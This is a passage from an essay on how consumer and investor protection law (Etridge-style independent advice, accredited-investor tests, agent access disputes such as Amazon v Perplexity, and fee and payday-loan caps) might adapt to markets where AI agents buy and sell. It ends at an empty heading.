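Even a loyal agent costs its user money if it bargains badly, so the law might try to make sure the weaker side has good help. English courts worked on this problem long before AI, in cases involving wives who had risked their homes for their husbands' businesses.

### A wife, a husband and a bank

Suppose a man needs £100,000 to keep his shop open. A bank will lend it if his wife guarantees the debt with her share of their house. She has always left money matters to him, and he tells her the papers are routine, so she signs. If the shop fails, she may lose her home.

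She may be able to escape through the law of undue influence, which lets a court set a deal aside because one side abused the other's trust or dependence. *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), a ruling by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, sets out the modern rules. If she shows that she trusted someone with her finances and that the deal calls for an explanation, she will normally win unless the other side can explain it. She need not prove that anybody threatened her. A gift of nearly everything a person owns calls for an explanation, unlike a birthday present. A wife's guarantee usually doesn't call for one, because most couples live off the same business, so she would need something more, such as evidence that her husband misled her about the risk.

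Even if she has that evidence, it was her husband who misled her, and the bank may not have known. If wives could easily cancel their guarantees, banks would stop lending against family homes, which many small businesses rely on to raise money. Auchmuty, in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, which rewrites the judgment from a feminist viewpoint, notes that the courts decided eleven such cases in the eight years before the House of Lords ruled in *Barclays Bank v. O'Brien* (1993). Under that ruling, a bank could not safely rely on a wife's guarantee unless it had taken reasonable steps to make sure she understood the risk.

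A bank could explain the risk to the wife in private, but banks preferred not to, because they feared later arguments about what a manager had promised. Instead they asked for a letter from a solicitor confirming that he had explained the documents to her. By 2001 the wives' lawyers were telling the Lords that the system was "a charade", that the solicitors' advice was often perfunctory, and that the banks knew it.

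The judges kept the solicitor's letter but tightened the procedure around it. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank now has to take these steps if it wants to rely on the letter:

1. It writes to her directly and asks her to choose a solicitor. It explains that his letter will stop her from disputing the guarantee later, and it waits for her reply.
2. It sends the solicitor the financial facts, including what her husband already owes and the purpose and terms of the new loan. If the husband refuses to let the bank share them, the loan cannot go ahead.
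3. If it suspects that her husband has misled or pressured her, it tells her solicitor why.
4. It gets the solicitor's written confirmation.

The solicitor has to meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid technical language. He must explain that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, how much she would be liable for, and that the bank might increase the loan without asking her. They should discuss what else could repay the debt if the business failed. He has to make clear that the choice is hers, and ask whether she wants to go ahead or have him negotiate, for example for a lower limit on what she guarantees. He cannot veto a deal merely because it is unwise, although he should stop acting for her if it is glaringly obvious that she is being grievously wronged.

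The court allowed the wife's solicitor to act for her husband too, as long as the solicitor sees no conflict of interest. The judges accepted that she might speak less freely to a shared solicitor, who might unconsciously put her interests second. But a separate solicitor would often add significantly to the cost, and some wives would rather talk to a lawyer they know.

### Does the advice change decisions?

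There is little direct evidence on how often such advice changes a wife's mind. In one case reported in the Estates Gazette, a solicitor had warned a woman that a mortgage on jointly owned property would benefit her husband alone and had no upper limit. He noted that she seemed "totally unconcerned", and the trial judge found that she had known what she was doing and wanted to go ahead. An appeal court later decided in her favour by a majority, relying on a broad view of solicitors' duties that the House of Lords rejected in 2001.

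In the House of Lords, Lord Bingham thought that the new steps should almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but would only reduce the risk that he had coerced her. Someone can understand a deal perfectly and still sign it because she is afraid to refuse. Of the failings that protection is meant to correct, independent advice remedies a lack of information better than it remedies dependence.

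The advice can also become a formality because the bank needs only the letter. If the solicitor advised her badly and the bank had no reason to know it, the guarantee normally stands and she has to sue him. The Law Gazette's *Family law* says the procedure enables the lender "to shift its loss" to the solicitor. That gives solicitors a reason to take the meeting seriously, but also to make sure they have a good record of it.

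British pensions are a second test of independent advice. Since 2015, most people who want to give up a guaranteed pension worth more than £30,000 have had to take advice first. Much of the advice the FCA later checked was not clearly suitable, and many advisers were paid only if the client went ahead. So an adviser can be independent of the seller and still have a financial reason to approve the deal.

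But advice can be worthwhile even if it changes few decisions. If a separate solicitor costs £500 and a failed guarantee costs a wife £100,000, the advice pays for itself by preventing one such loss in every 200 cases. This calculation leaves out the sound businesses that would lose a loan because the advice frightened off a guarantor.

### Helpers for every purchase

An AI adviser might cost a few pence instead of £500, which would remove the main reason the Lords gave for letting a husband and wife share a solicitor. People could also get advice on purchases too small to justify paying a human adviser.

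Some legal scholars argue that American consumer law has neglected this kind of help since the 1930s. Congress then gave unions the right to organise workers, and soon placed special duties on investment advisers. Consumers got a regulator, the FTC, that could stop sellers' unfair and deceptive practices, but the law did not provide anyone to shop on their behalf. Few people at the time had an agent even when buying a house.

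On this view, regulators cannot keep up with all the ways companies get people to overpay. Customers of the ticket site StubHub spent 21 percent more when fees appeared late in the checkout. People on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, paid about 30 percent more for medicines because they had chosen the wrong plan. The law could help AI agents compare final prices and plans for everyone, instead of banning each practice. It would have to stop large companies from shutting these agents out and ensure that the agents are trustworthy, perhaps through a fiduciary duty.

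Lawmakers can also order existing companies to help consumers. When an American disputes a credit-card charge for faulty goods, the card company has to investigate, and it may withhold the money from the shop in the meantime. The customer gets a powerful company's help without hiring anyone. This approach appeals to people who distrust heavy regulation, since the government doesn't have to decide what a fair price is, but it protects people only as well as their helpers can.

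### A guaranteed agent, or a matched one

In Anthropic's office market, customers with weaker AI agents paid more and got no hint of it. One possible remedy is a baseline agent, a decent one that the state guarantees to everyone, much as Britain provides free pension guidance.

Suppose agents have ability scores, and a buyer overpays by 1 percent for each point by which the seller's agent outscores the buyer's. If the seller's agent scores 10 and a cheap buyer's agent scores 4, the buyer overpays by $60 on a $1,000 purchase. A free agent that scores 7 cuts this to $30. If the seller then upgrades to an agent that scores 13, the buyer overpays by $60 again. A fixed baseline would therefore soon be out of date, and the state would have to keep raising it to stay within a set distance of the best commercial agents.

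However, much of a helper's work does not involve competing with the other side. An agent that compares the yearly fees of two pension products gets the same answer however clever the seller's system is. Similarly, the solicitor in *Etridge* is valuable mainly because he explains the deal, which he can do without outwitting the bank. A baseline agent would do more good by comparing products, spotting hidden fees and keeping to a budget than by haggling.

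Another possible remedy is to let a company bargain with a customer only through an AI about as good as hers. This would be hard to do because results depend on more than the model. In simulated shops, sellers probably had an advantage because only they knew the wholesale cost, and giving both sides the same model would not remove that advantage. A company could also have a modest chatbot talk to the customer while a stronger system set the prices. An inspector would have to examine everything that influenced the offer, not just the agent that delivered it.

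A marketplace could make matching simpler by supplying both sides with the same model and sales data. But it would need a reason to treat both fairly, and most marketplaces earn their money from sellers.

Neither remedy does much for people who choose a bad agent when a better one is free. They can't see the better deal they missed, so they have no reason to switch. Independent testers could have each agent make the same purchases, then publish the prices each one paid. Even if few people read the results, the state could use them to choose the baseline agent, and phone makers could use them to choose a default.

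### Amazon against the agents

Even a good AI agent is no use in a shop it cannot get into. The most important dispute over access is about Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop for a user by sending screenshots of her browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. In October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Perplexity refused to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November.

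Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out. A customer's permission to use her account was not enough, because Amazon had not given permission too, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled that order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. Only her browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers, and the assistant was her tool. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts the shop from there. The Ninth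 Circuit also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. The new version of its complaint, filed on 21 September, also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

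The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". A customer may therefore be unable to use her own assistant there because of a term in a contract that almost nobody reads.

Some of Amazon's complaints deserve serious attention. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, which would be dangerous if thieves stole them. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps and argues that a business should be able to decide whether to take part. But a shop has a commercial reason to exclude an agent that would find the same goods cheaper elsewhere, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant.

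*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes three principles for such disputes. People should normally be able to use an agent for anything they may do themselves. Agents should disclose who sent them and why, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. Platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and should use the mildest restriction that works. Under these principles, Amazon could require Muse to identify itself and could slow it down if it overloaded Amazon's servers, but could not ban it for comparing prices. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would turn a similar right of access into law.

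### Two bots and a $100 refund

Once both sides have capable agents, they may spend more on fighting each other without either gaining an advantage. Hoffman, a law professor, makes this argument about disputes after a purchase in *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes*. AI lets a customer write a lawyer's letter for almost nothing, so the company replies with a bot, and the two argue over what "timely" or "reasonable" means in an unread contract. Hoffman expects companies to redraft their contracts in response and gain slightly overall.

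A simple model shows how much such a fight could waste. Suppose a customer and a company dispute a $100 refund. She spends *x* on the argument, the company spends *y*, and her chance of winning is her share of the total spending. On average she gains

100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

If arguing costs both sides the same, each does best to spend $25 when the other spends $25. She wins half the time, just as she would if both had spent $1, but together they have used up $50. If AI halves the cost of each letter, both sides send twice as many and still spend $25 each.

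But the customer is better off than before she had an AI. She would not have hired a lawyer over $100, so the company would have kept the money. Now she wins $50 on average and spends $25. If her claim was good, the result is fairer, even though the two sides together have $50 less. A company that expects a fight over every bad refusal may also refuse fewer good claims, which would mean fewer fights. Hoffman's objection is strongest where contracts are vague and neither side is clearly right.

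He also doubts that the customer's gain will last. He thinks AI companies now sell computing power below its long-run price to win users, and that when the price rises, customers will be less able to afford it than the companies they have disputes with. In the model, if each letter costs the customer three times as much as the company, her chance of winning falls to 25 percent. She spends about $19 to win $25 on average, so she has little to gain from the dispute. The price of computing may not rise as he expects, but a company that handles thousands of similar disputes would still have an advantage over a customer with only one, because it can spread its costs across them.

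Hoffman suggests that states could subsidise computing power for legal-aid groups and public law clinics, although he thinks this politically unlikely and admits that it fits poorly with his claim that the fighting is wasteful. He has more hope for rules that leave less to fight about, such as standards for customers' time on hold and a requirement to give reasons for refusing a claim. Users' agents are likewise least wasteful where the shop has to answer a clear question, such as what a product will cost in total, and most wasteful where each side gains only by outlasting the other.

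### Borrowing the solicitor's meeting

An AI could also be the source of the undue influence. The House of Lords declined to list the relationships that count, because the test is how much trust one side has placed in the other. The relationship between a bank and its customer usually doesn't count, but the relationship between an AI assistant and someone who has asked it about her health, family and money every day for two years might. Courts have also extended banks' duties beyond couples. In one case a junior employee had given an unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft, with her flat as security, and the court held that the bank should have taken precautions. A court could extend these duties to a pension company that pays an AI assistant to send it customers.

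Suppose the woman with $200,000 agrees to move her savings during a chat with a pension company's AI. Under a rule modelled on *Etridge*, the company could not rely on her agreement until an independent adviser, human or AI, had gone through the deal with her. Three conditions of the solicitor's meeting matter most.

An AI adviser must be independent of the seller. It should take no money from the seller, and the seller's AI should stay out of the conversation, as the husband must stay out of the meeting. The law could be stricter here than the Lords were, because a separate AI adviser costs little. Using a model from a different developer would also help, since two copies of one model may make the same mistakes about investing.

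The adviser also needs the facts, so the seller should have to send it the fees, the penalties for leaving and any commission in a form that software can read, along with the transcript of the sales conversation. If the seller's AI told her that her old plan was about to raise its fees, the adviser could check the claim and correct it if it was false, which a week's silence would not do.

The advice has to come before she commits. Several of the wives in the *Etridge* appeals became involved only when the loan was nearly ready. An adviser that appears on the last screen, after an hour of persuasion, would face the same problem. It would work better at the start of a waiting period, so that she had time to think about its advice.

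AI could also turn this advice into a formality faster than solicitors did. A seller could ask every customer's AI agent to confirm that the customer had understood, and millions of agents could do so within a second. A better confirmation would include the customer's own answer to a question such as "How much more will this cost you over 20 years?" Somebody also has to pay if the advice is bad. A wife can sue her solicitor, who carries insurance. If an AI adviser's terms of service exclude all liability, the seller should not be able to rely on that adviser's confirmation.

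The seller should not decide who needs the advice either. A bank has to take precautions even if the wife is a director of the borrowing company. The House of Lords wanted a rule that banks could apply without first working out how much each wife knew or how far she trusted her husband.

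## Should protection depend on how sophisticated a person is?

Under investment law, unlike the rules in *Etridge*, protection depends on a judgment about what each person can handle. People judged able to look after themselves get more choice and less protection. This sorting does harm if it puts people in the wrong group. It may also become pointless if even experienced investors can't protect themselves against an AI seller.

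### Who counts as sophisticated?

An American company that sells shares to the public has to publish detailed information about its business. It can avoid most of this by selling privately to accredited investors, whom the law presumes able to judge a deal or to bear the loss if it fails. Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025) set out the main tests in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*. A person qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, not counting her main home, an income above $200,000 a year ($300,000 together with a spouse), or certain licences to sell or advise on investments. The woman with $200,000 of retirement savings probably fails all of these tests, while a dentist with $1.1 million in retirement accounts passes even if he has never chosen a fund himself.

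In September 2026 the SEC asked for comments on further ways to qualify, including accountancy and financial planning credentials and a new exam written by FINRA (SEC, 2026). According to *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026), candidates would pay about $100 to answer roughly 75 multiple-choice questions in two hours, and a pass would last ten years.

European Union law divides investors into retail and professional clients. Individuals start as retail clients but can ask for professional status, which removes many protections, including limits on trading with borrowed money. To qualify, they must meet at least two of three tests, and the firm must assess their expertise. In 2025 negotiators agreed to relax these tests, according to CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy*.

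| | Test in force | Relaxed test |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | 10 large trades per quarter over the past year | 15 large trades in three years, 30 in the past year, or 10 of over €30,000 in unlisted companies in five years |
| Portfolio | More than €500,000 | More than €250,000 on average over three years |
| Background | A year of professional work in finance | The same, or relevant education or training |

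The relaxed tests were in the same package as the tighter conditions for commissions. The European Parliament unexpectedly voted against that package on 12 November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026), so the old tests still apply. The fund industry had urged MEPs to reject the package, arguing in EFAMA's *Open letter to MEPs on RIS* that it would make regulation more complicated.

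Retail clients who buy complex products without advice face an appropriateness test, in which the firm asks what they know about such products and warns them if they seem to know too little. Unlike a suitability duty, the test does not cover whether clients need the product or could afford to lose the money. They can usually go ahead despite the warning.

### Does the line follow ability?

In 1983, only 1.8 percent of American households met the financial tests for accredited investors. By 2022, 18.5 percent did, or 24.3 million households, and SEC staff expect the share to reach about 30 percent by 2032, according to Cooley (2023). Inflation roughly tripled prices while the thresholds stayed the same, so the increase does not show that Americans became much better at judging investments. InvestmentNews' *Private securities investor threshold needs a rethink, warns advisor* reports that thresholds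 adjusted for inflation would have reached about $3 million in net worth and $607,000 in income by 2022. Only 6.5 percent of households would then have qualified.

The SEC already adjusts for inflation a similar test, which determines which clients an adviser may charge a share of their investment gains. The test's net worth threshold rose from $2.2 million to $2.7 million in June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Raises Threshold for Qualified Client Status* (2026). Three months later, the SEC proposed letting advisers charge such fees to any accredited investor, which would in effect lower the threshold to $1 million. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to adjust the accredited investor thresholds every five years, but the old figures still applied in October 2026.

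Wealth is some indication of financial knowledge. Carman and colleagues, who work mostly at the SEC, analyzed a survey of 6,392 Americans and found that accredited investors answered an average of 5.9 of 11 questions about mutual funds correctly, compared with 3.7 for other investors. The gap in numeracy was much smaller, with averages of 1.6 and 1.4 correct answers out of three.

But a difference between averages is a poor guide to individuals, especially when one group is much larger. The survey included 881 accredited investors and 4,160 investors who didn't qualify. If scores on the mutual fund questions follow a bell curve, about 850 of the investors who didn't qualify, or a fifth of them, did better than the average accredited investor, as did about 440 accredited investors. So roughly two-thirds of the investors who scored that well were in the group the rule treats as needing protection.

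The law trusts accredited investors to manage with less information, but qualifying as one does not mean that a person can resist a sales pitch. Among accredited investors, 16.6 percent said that someone had once convinced them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return, compared with 10.1 percent of other investors. Some may have been thinking of ordinary bank deposits, and rich people probably hear more pitches.

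Wealth is better evidence that someone can bear a loss, but how much they can bear also depends on what the money is for. The dentist's $1.1 million may have to support him for 30 years. If the net worth test left out retirement accounts, the share of Americans who qualify would fall from 12.6 to 9.4 percent.

### Helping customers to fail upwards

A firm that sells risky products gains when a customer moves into the less protected group, so it has a reason to encourage the move. Britain kept the EU's client categories after leaving the Union, and the FCA found firms offering customers incentives to become professional clients and presenting this as a higher status, according to DLA Piper (2026). *Client categorisation*, by the law firm Burness Paull, describes a client whose written explanation mentioned only "blue chip stocks", the shares of large, well-known companies. Owning such shares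 doesn't show that someone understands riskier products.

In December 2025 the FCA proposed dropping the numerical tests for individuals, which it considers too narrow and open to misuse. Firms would instead have to assess each client's expertise, though people with more than £10 million to invest could opt out of retail protection without an assessment. Firms would have a year to check their existing professional clients against the new rules, according to HSF Kramer.

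American companies that advertise private deals have to verify that buyers are accredited. In March 2025 SEC staff agreed that a company could usually accept a minimum investment of $200,000, together with the buyer's written assurances, as proof. A woman with only $200,000 could therefore appear rich enough to qualify by investing all of it. She would have to sign a false statement, but a persuasive salesman might tell her that everybody signs it.

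Testing what people know avoids this problem but creates others. In August 2026 FINRA barred a salesman for using internet-connected glasses to cheat in a licensing exam (Cohen, 2026, *FINRA bars NYLIFE rep who used smart glasses to cheat*). An appropriateness test taken at home is even easier to cheat on, since the customer can have an AI assistant open. Even a customer who passes honestly has shown only that she can answer questions when nobody is trying to sell her anything.

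An AI counterparty could also coach her without cheating, by teaching her whatever the test covers and then selling her the product the same evening. If the law lets people give up protection, the AI can persuade them to do so, perhaps by offering a discount to customers who declare themselves experienced. An inspector could look for such offers in the transcripts, but would find it harder to tell coaching from education.

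### The average consumer has biases too

EU consumer law mostly avoids sorting individuals by sophistication. When a court decides whether a sales practice is unfair, it asks how the practice would affect an average consumer, who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the court asks how it would affect an average member of that group instead. Terryn and Martos Marquez report the criticism that the average-consumer standard ignores people's biases and so lets companies exploit them.

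The EU's Court of Justice dealt with that criticism in November 2024, in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) explains that the lender had offered people a loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. Italy's competition authority feared that customers would think they had to buy the insurance to get the loan, so it wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures.

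The Court accepted that an average consumer can have cognitive biases, according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025). But the mere risk that a practice triggers a bias doesn't make the practice unfair. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) call the ruling a cautious update, because an authority still has to establish that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. An authority that has found a practice unfair may require a gap between the signatures, unless a milder measure would work equally well.

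This burden of proof is heavy when sellers are human, but experiments could make it lighter with AI. An authority could compare a lender's chatbot with a neutral page, as Salvi and colleagues compared a chatbot with a search engine for e-books, and measure how many more people buy the insurance through the chatbot. The authority would still have to show that the chatbot impaired their judgement, since honest persuasion changes decisions too. The lender may already have much of the evidence, because online sellers routinely test one pitch against another.

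### Everyone has a bad night

Terryn and Martos Marquez report a more radical argument, that most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable in digital markets. The seller holds data about them and controls what they see, so vulnerability comes from how the market works as well as from the person. The European Commission's guidance already treats vulnerability as changing with the situation. A surgeon who bargains well at noon may agree to terms she would normally refuse at two in the morning, a week after her husband's death. An AI that talks to her every day can recognise that moment, whereas a salesman would call then only by luck.

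If everybody counts as vulnerable, however, the word no longer distinguishes the people who need the most help, such as somebody with early dementia. Courts also can't use it to tell which sales are unfair. Terryn and Martos Marquez accept that reinterpreting the word won't be enough and want lawmakers to deal with the sources of vulnerability in digital markets. Lawmakers could, for example, forbid an AI counterparty to use signs of grief, exhaustion or panic when it decides what to offer and when. Inspectors could test compliance with invented customers, only some of whom mention a recent death.

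### When the seller outmatches both groups

Suppose again that a buyer overpays by 1 percent for each point of skill the seller has over them. With a salesman who has 5 points, a beginner with 2 overpays by 3 percent and an experienced investor with 4 overpays by 1 percent, so it makes sense to protect the beginner first. If an AI with 20 points replaces the salesman, the beginner overpays by 18 percent and the investor by 16. Both now need help, so the difference in their sophistication no longer shows who needs protection.

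Knowledge would still give the investor some protection. If she knows that a yearly fee of 1 percent is high for an index fund, the other side's skill doesn't change that. People also did about as well as AI in experiments where they haggled with it over numbers alone. The distinction between sophisticated and unsophisticated investors first stops being meaningful where a deal depends on claims the buyer can't check, or where the AI can keep talking until she changes her mind. Even there, wealth remains relevant, but only because it determines how much she can afford to lose.

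### The price of keeping people out

Protecting everyone the same way would be simple and easy to check, but some protections work by excluding people. Representative Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, argues that Americans too often "need wealth to access the investments that can help build wealth" (Almazora, 2026, *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients*). The chief executive of Robinhood, a trading app that would presumably gain customers from wider access, made a similar case in November 2026 (Alois, 2026, *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam*).

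The objection is strong if the excluded deals are good. Suppose the woman could put $20,000 into a private fund that earns 8 percent a year instead of the 5 percent she would earn elsewhere. Keeping her out would cost her about $40,000 over 20 years. If the fund would have lost everything, keeping her out saves her $53,000. If those are the only two outcomes, letting her in benefits her on average only if the fund's chance of success is above 57 percent.

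She may struggle to estimate that chance. Private loans rarely trade, so their reported value rests heavily on assumptions, and Hunter warns that new investors could overpay if valuations are too high. Akerlof's used-car problem also applies, since a company that professional investors are competing to fund has little need of her $20,000. Accredited investors are already allowed to buy private securities, but only 4.3 percent told Carman and colleagues that they owned any.

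This objection is much weaker against protections that don't keep anyone out of a deal. A rich and experienced buyer can still make the deal under a ban on deception, a short waiting period or a requirement to state costs clearly, so there is little reason to let her waive these protections when the seller is an AI.

### Sort by the stake

For riskier products, the law can limit how much people invest instead of basing protection on how sophisticated they are. In some American offerings, people who aren't accredited investors can already invest up to 10 percent of their annual income or net worth, whichever is greater. A woman with a net worth of $200,000 and a lower income could then invest, and lose, at most $20,000 in the deal, however persuasive the seller's AI is.

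Limits of this kind have to cover more than one deal. If an investor may put 10 percent of her money into each of ten offerings, she can still lose everything, and an AI that sells all ten could persuade her to buy each one. American crowdfunding rules therefore apply the limit to the total a person invests through crowdfunding in a year. But each seller sees only part of her finances, so the limit depends on her answering honestly unless somebody keeps a shared record. Sellers could also use that record to see who still has money left to invest.

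For ordinary shopping, a fixed price threshold would work better than a test of the buyer's wealth. The law could reserve its stricter checks for purchases above, say, $1,000, and nobody would have to prove their net worth to buy headphones. This would often give rich people more protection than they have now, because they make the largest deals.

### Sophisticated when represented

Downing's Informed Investor Access Act, introduced in July 2026, would treat a person as accredited for a particular deal if a registered adviser or broker gives her personalised advice about it. Similarly, since 1982 a company selling securities privately has been able to accept a limited number of unaccredited buyers if each can evaluate the deal alone or with a representative who is generally independent of the seller.

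That independence matters because, under Downing's bill, a broker who earns a commission on a private fund could make a client eligible to invest in it by recommending it. Regulation Best Interest would still apply, but it doesn't forbid the commission. One of the groups supporting the bill represents alternative investment firms, which would be able to sell to more people under it.

An AI agent could let far more people use the older rule. The woman would count as sophisticated for a particular deal if a capable agent not paid by the seller's side had examined it for her. The FINRA exam would be a poor test of such an agent, since a leading AI model would probably pass it easily. A better test would give the agent hundreds of deals, some of them bad, and let sellers' AI systems argue for each one. The agent would have to pass again whenever the sellers' systems improved.

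An investor could still ignore her agent's advice. If having an agent were enough to qualify her for a deal, the seller would only have to persuade her to overrule it, so she should qualify only when the agent recommends the deal. But if a popular agent misjudged a fund, it could let in a million people on the same day, so it would still be worth limiting how much people who qualify this way can invest.

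## When is it better to restrict the deal itself?

A limit on how much someone may put into risky products protects her even if she misunderstands them. Price caps, bans on particular contract terms and limits on product features work in the same way. Even a very persuasive seller cannot lawfully collect a banned fee. Such rules also prevent some deals that would have been good for the buyer, and critics argue that sellers raise their other prices. Researchers and regulators have measured what happened when governments restricted credit cards, payday loans and leveraged trading.

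### Credit-card fees

American banks used to let customers spend past their credit limit and then charge them a fee. The CARD Act of 2009 banned this fee unless the customer had agreed to it in advance, and allowed it at most once per monthly bill. New limits on late fees followed in August 2010. The Act also required a notice on each monthly statement showing what the debt would cost if the customer made only the minimum payments, and what she would have to pay each month to clear it in 36 months.

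The effects of the fee limits and the notice can therefore be compared on the same customers. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. The financial crisis was also changing borrowing in those years, so they compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act did not cover. Small-business cards resemble consumer cards in that the holder is personally liable for the debt, banks check the same credit score, and many people use them for private shopping. Fees on the two kinds of card had moved in parallel before the Act, so business cards could serve as the comparison, as wheel insurance did in the study of GAP insurance. The table shows how much further fees fell on consumer cards.

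| Customer's credit score | Fall in yearly fees, as a share of debt | Fall per account per year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 660 | 5.3 percentage points | $57.69 |
| Above 660 | 0.5 points | $7.59 |
| All customers | 1.6 points | $22.58 |

Americans owed $744 billion on their cards in early 2010, so the fee limits' saving of 1.6 percent came to $11.9 billion a year. The notice raised the share of customers paying at the 36-month rate by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. That saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, less than a two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved. Many people who banked online would have seen the notice only if they opened the full statement.

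The largest part of the saving for people with low credit scores came from lower spending on over-limit fees, which customers could still agree to pay. So the Act succeeded partly by changing the default, so that customers who did nothing were no longer charged the fee.

### Did the banks get the money back?

The banks' lobby, and even some supporters of fee limits, expected banks to make up for the lost fees with higher interest rates. Agarwal and colleagues explain when this should happen. If competition has already pushed the total price of a card down to its cost, a bank that loses one fee has to raise another price. A bank can also recover the money if customers consider every fee when choosing a card, because they will accept a higher interest rate in return for lower fees.

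Fees that customers overlook are different, because a bank that can no longer charge them may recover only part of the money, or none, by raising its interest rate. Customers who never noticed the fees don't think the card has become cheaper, so they are no more willing to accept a higher rate. Suppose a bank earns $30 in interest and $20 in unnoticed fees from each of 100 customers, and would lose 16 of them if it charged $5 more in interest. It earns $5,000 now and would earn only 84 × $55 = $4,620 after the increase, so it doesn't raise the rate. If the law abolishes the fees, its income falls to $3,000, and raising the rate would reduce that further, to 84 × $35 = $2,940. If only 12 customers would leave, the increase would become profitable once the fees were abolished, but the bank would then earn 88 × $35 = $3,080, recovering just $80 of the $2,000 it had lost.

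Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the banks did. Interest charges did not rise, even on new accounts, where banks had more freedom to set terms, and credit limits did not fall. The best estimate of the amount recovered is about zero, but the data cannot rule out a recovery of up to 61 percent, which would still leave customers $4.6 billion a year better off. The data also end about two years after the limits took effect, too soon to show whether lower profits drove banks out of the market. In a related case, Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech found that banks recovered about 30 percent of what they lost when the United States capped the fees that shops pay on debit-card purchases.

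When a rule caps a fee, AI sellers may recover more of the lost revenue than other sellers would. A bank with one advertised interest rate loses customers when it raises that rate, but an AI seller that sets a separate rate for each person can raise rates only for those who are unlikely to leave. A cap on a product's total cost is harder to get around than a cap on one fee. Users' agents could add up hidden fees and make them visible, and sellers could then replace a banned fee with an openly higher price. But customers with such agents would have less need of the cap.

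### Capping the whole cost of a payday loan

British payday lenders once charged up to 4 percent a day, according to the FCA's *High-cost short-term credit*. On £200 borrowed for 30 days, that came to £240 in interest. Since January 2015, interest and fees may not exceed 0.8 percent a day, or £48 on the same loan, and the fee for missing a payment may not exceed £15. Total charges may not exceed the amount borrowed, so someone who borrows £200 never has to repay more than £400.

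The FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) reviewed the cap's first two years and found that the cost of a typical loan had fallen from over £100 to about £60. About 760,000 people a year were taking out an average of five loans each, so together they saved roughly £150 million. The FCA also found that default rates in 2016 were about a third of what they had been in 2014. Lenders had earned around half their revenue from late payment and default before the cap, and between 20 and 25 percent afterwards.

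The cap was not the only reason for this improvement. The FCA had also limited how often borrowers could renew a loan, made lenders check whether people could afford to repay, and forced some of them to refund customers. Lending had already fallen sharply in 2014, before the cap began. The FCA did not try to separate the effects of these measures. It also found that first-time borrowers were still more likely to run into trouble with other debts than their credit history predicted, and that this gap was as large as it had been just before the cap. High prices were therefore probably not the main cause of the added risk.

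Lower prices make some borrowers unprofitable to serve, and the FCA expected about 11 percent of borrowers to lose access to these loans. It later surveyed people lenders had turned down, and 63 percent said the refusal was for the best. About 15 percent took out another kind of credit, and about 25 percent turned to friends, family or other informal sources. The FCA found no robust evidence that refusals were driving people to illegal lenders. But people may come to accept a refusal later, and illegal loans don't appear in credit records.

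Lenders adapted by lending for longer. *The impact of the FCA rules on the payday loan industry*, by the British debt charity StepChange, describes a shift to loans of three to six months, which have smaller repayments but leave more time for interest to build up. At the maximum rate, borrowing £200 for a month costs £48 in interest. Repaying the £200 in six equal monthly parts costs up to £168 in interest. The daily limit allows this, and only the limit on the total cost keeps such loans from becoming even more expensive.

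According to the Credit Research Centre (2026) at the University of Edinburgh, the FCA kept the cap in 2017 and promised to review it after three years, but postponed the review because of Covid and the rising cost of living. In September 2026 the FCA decided against a new data analysis because lenders and consumer groups broadly supported the cap. The best evidence for the cap is therefore almost ten years old.

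A cap can also lead lenders to charge the maximum it allows. The FCA recently studied the credit that lets people pay for car or home insurance monthly. A cap there might have had this effect and also cut off customers with poor credit, according to the law firm HFW. The cost of this credit had fallen since 2022, and the FCA decided against measures for the whole sector, according to GRIP's *FCA final report on premium finance* (2026).

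### Smaller bets

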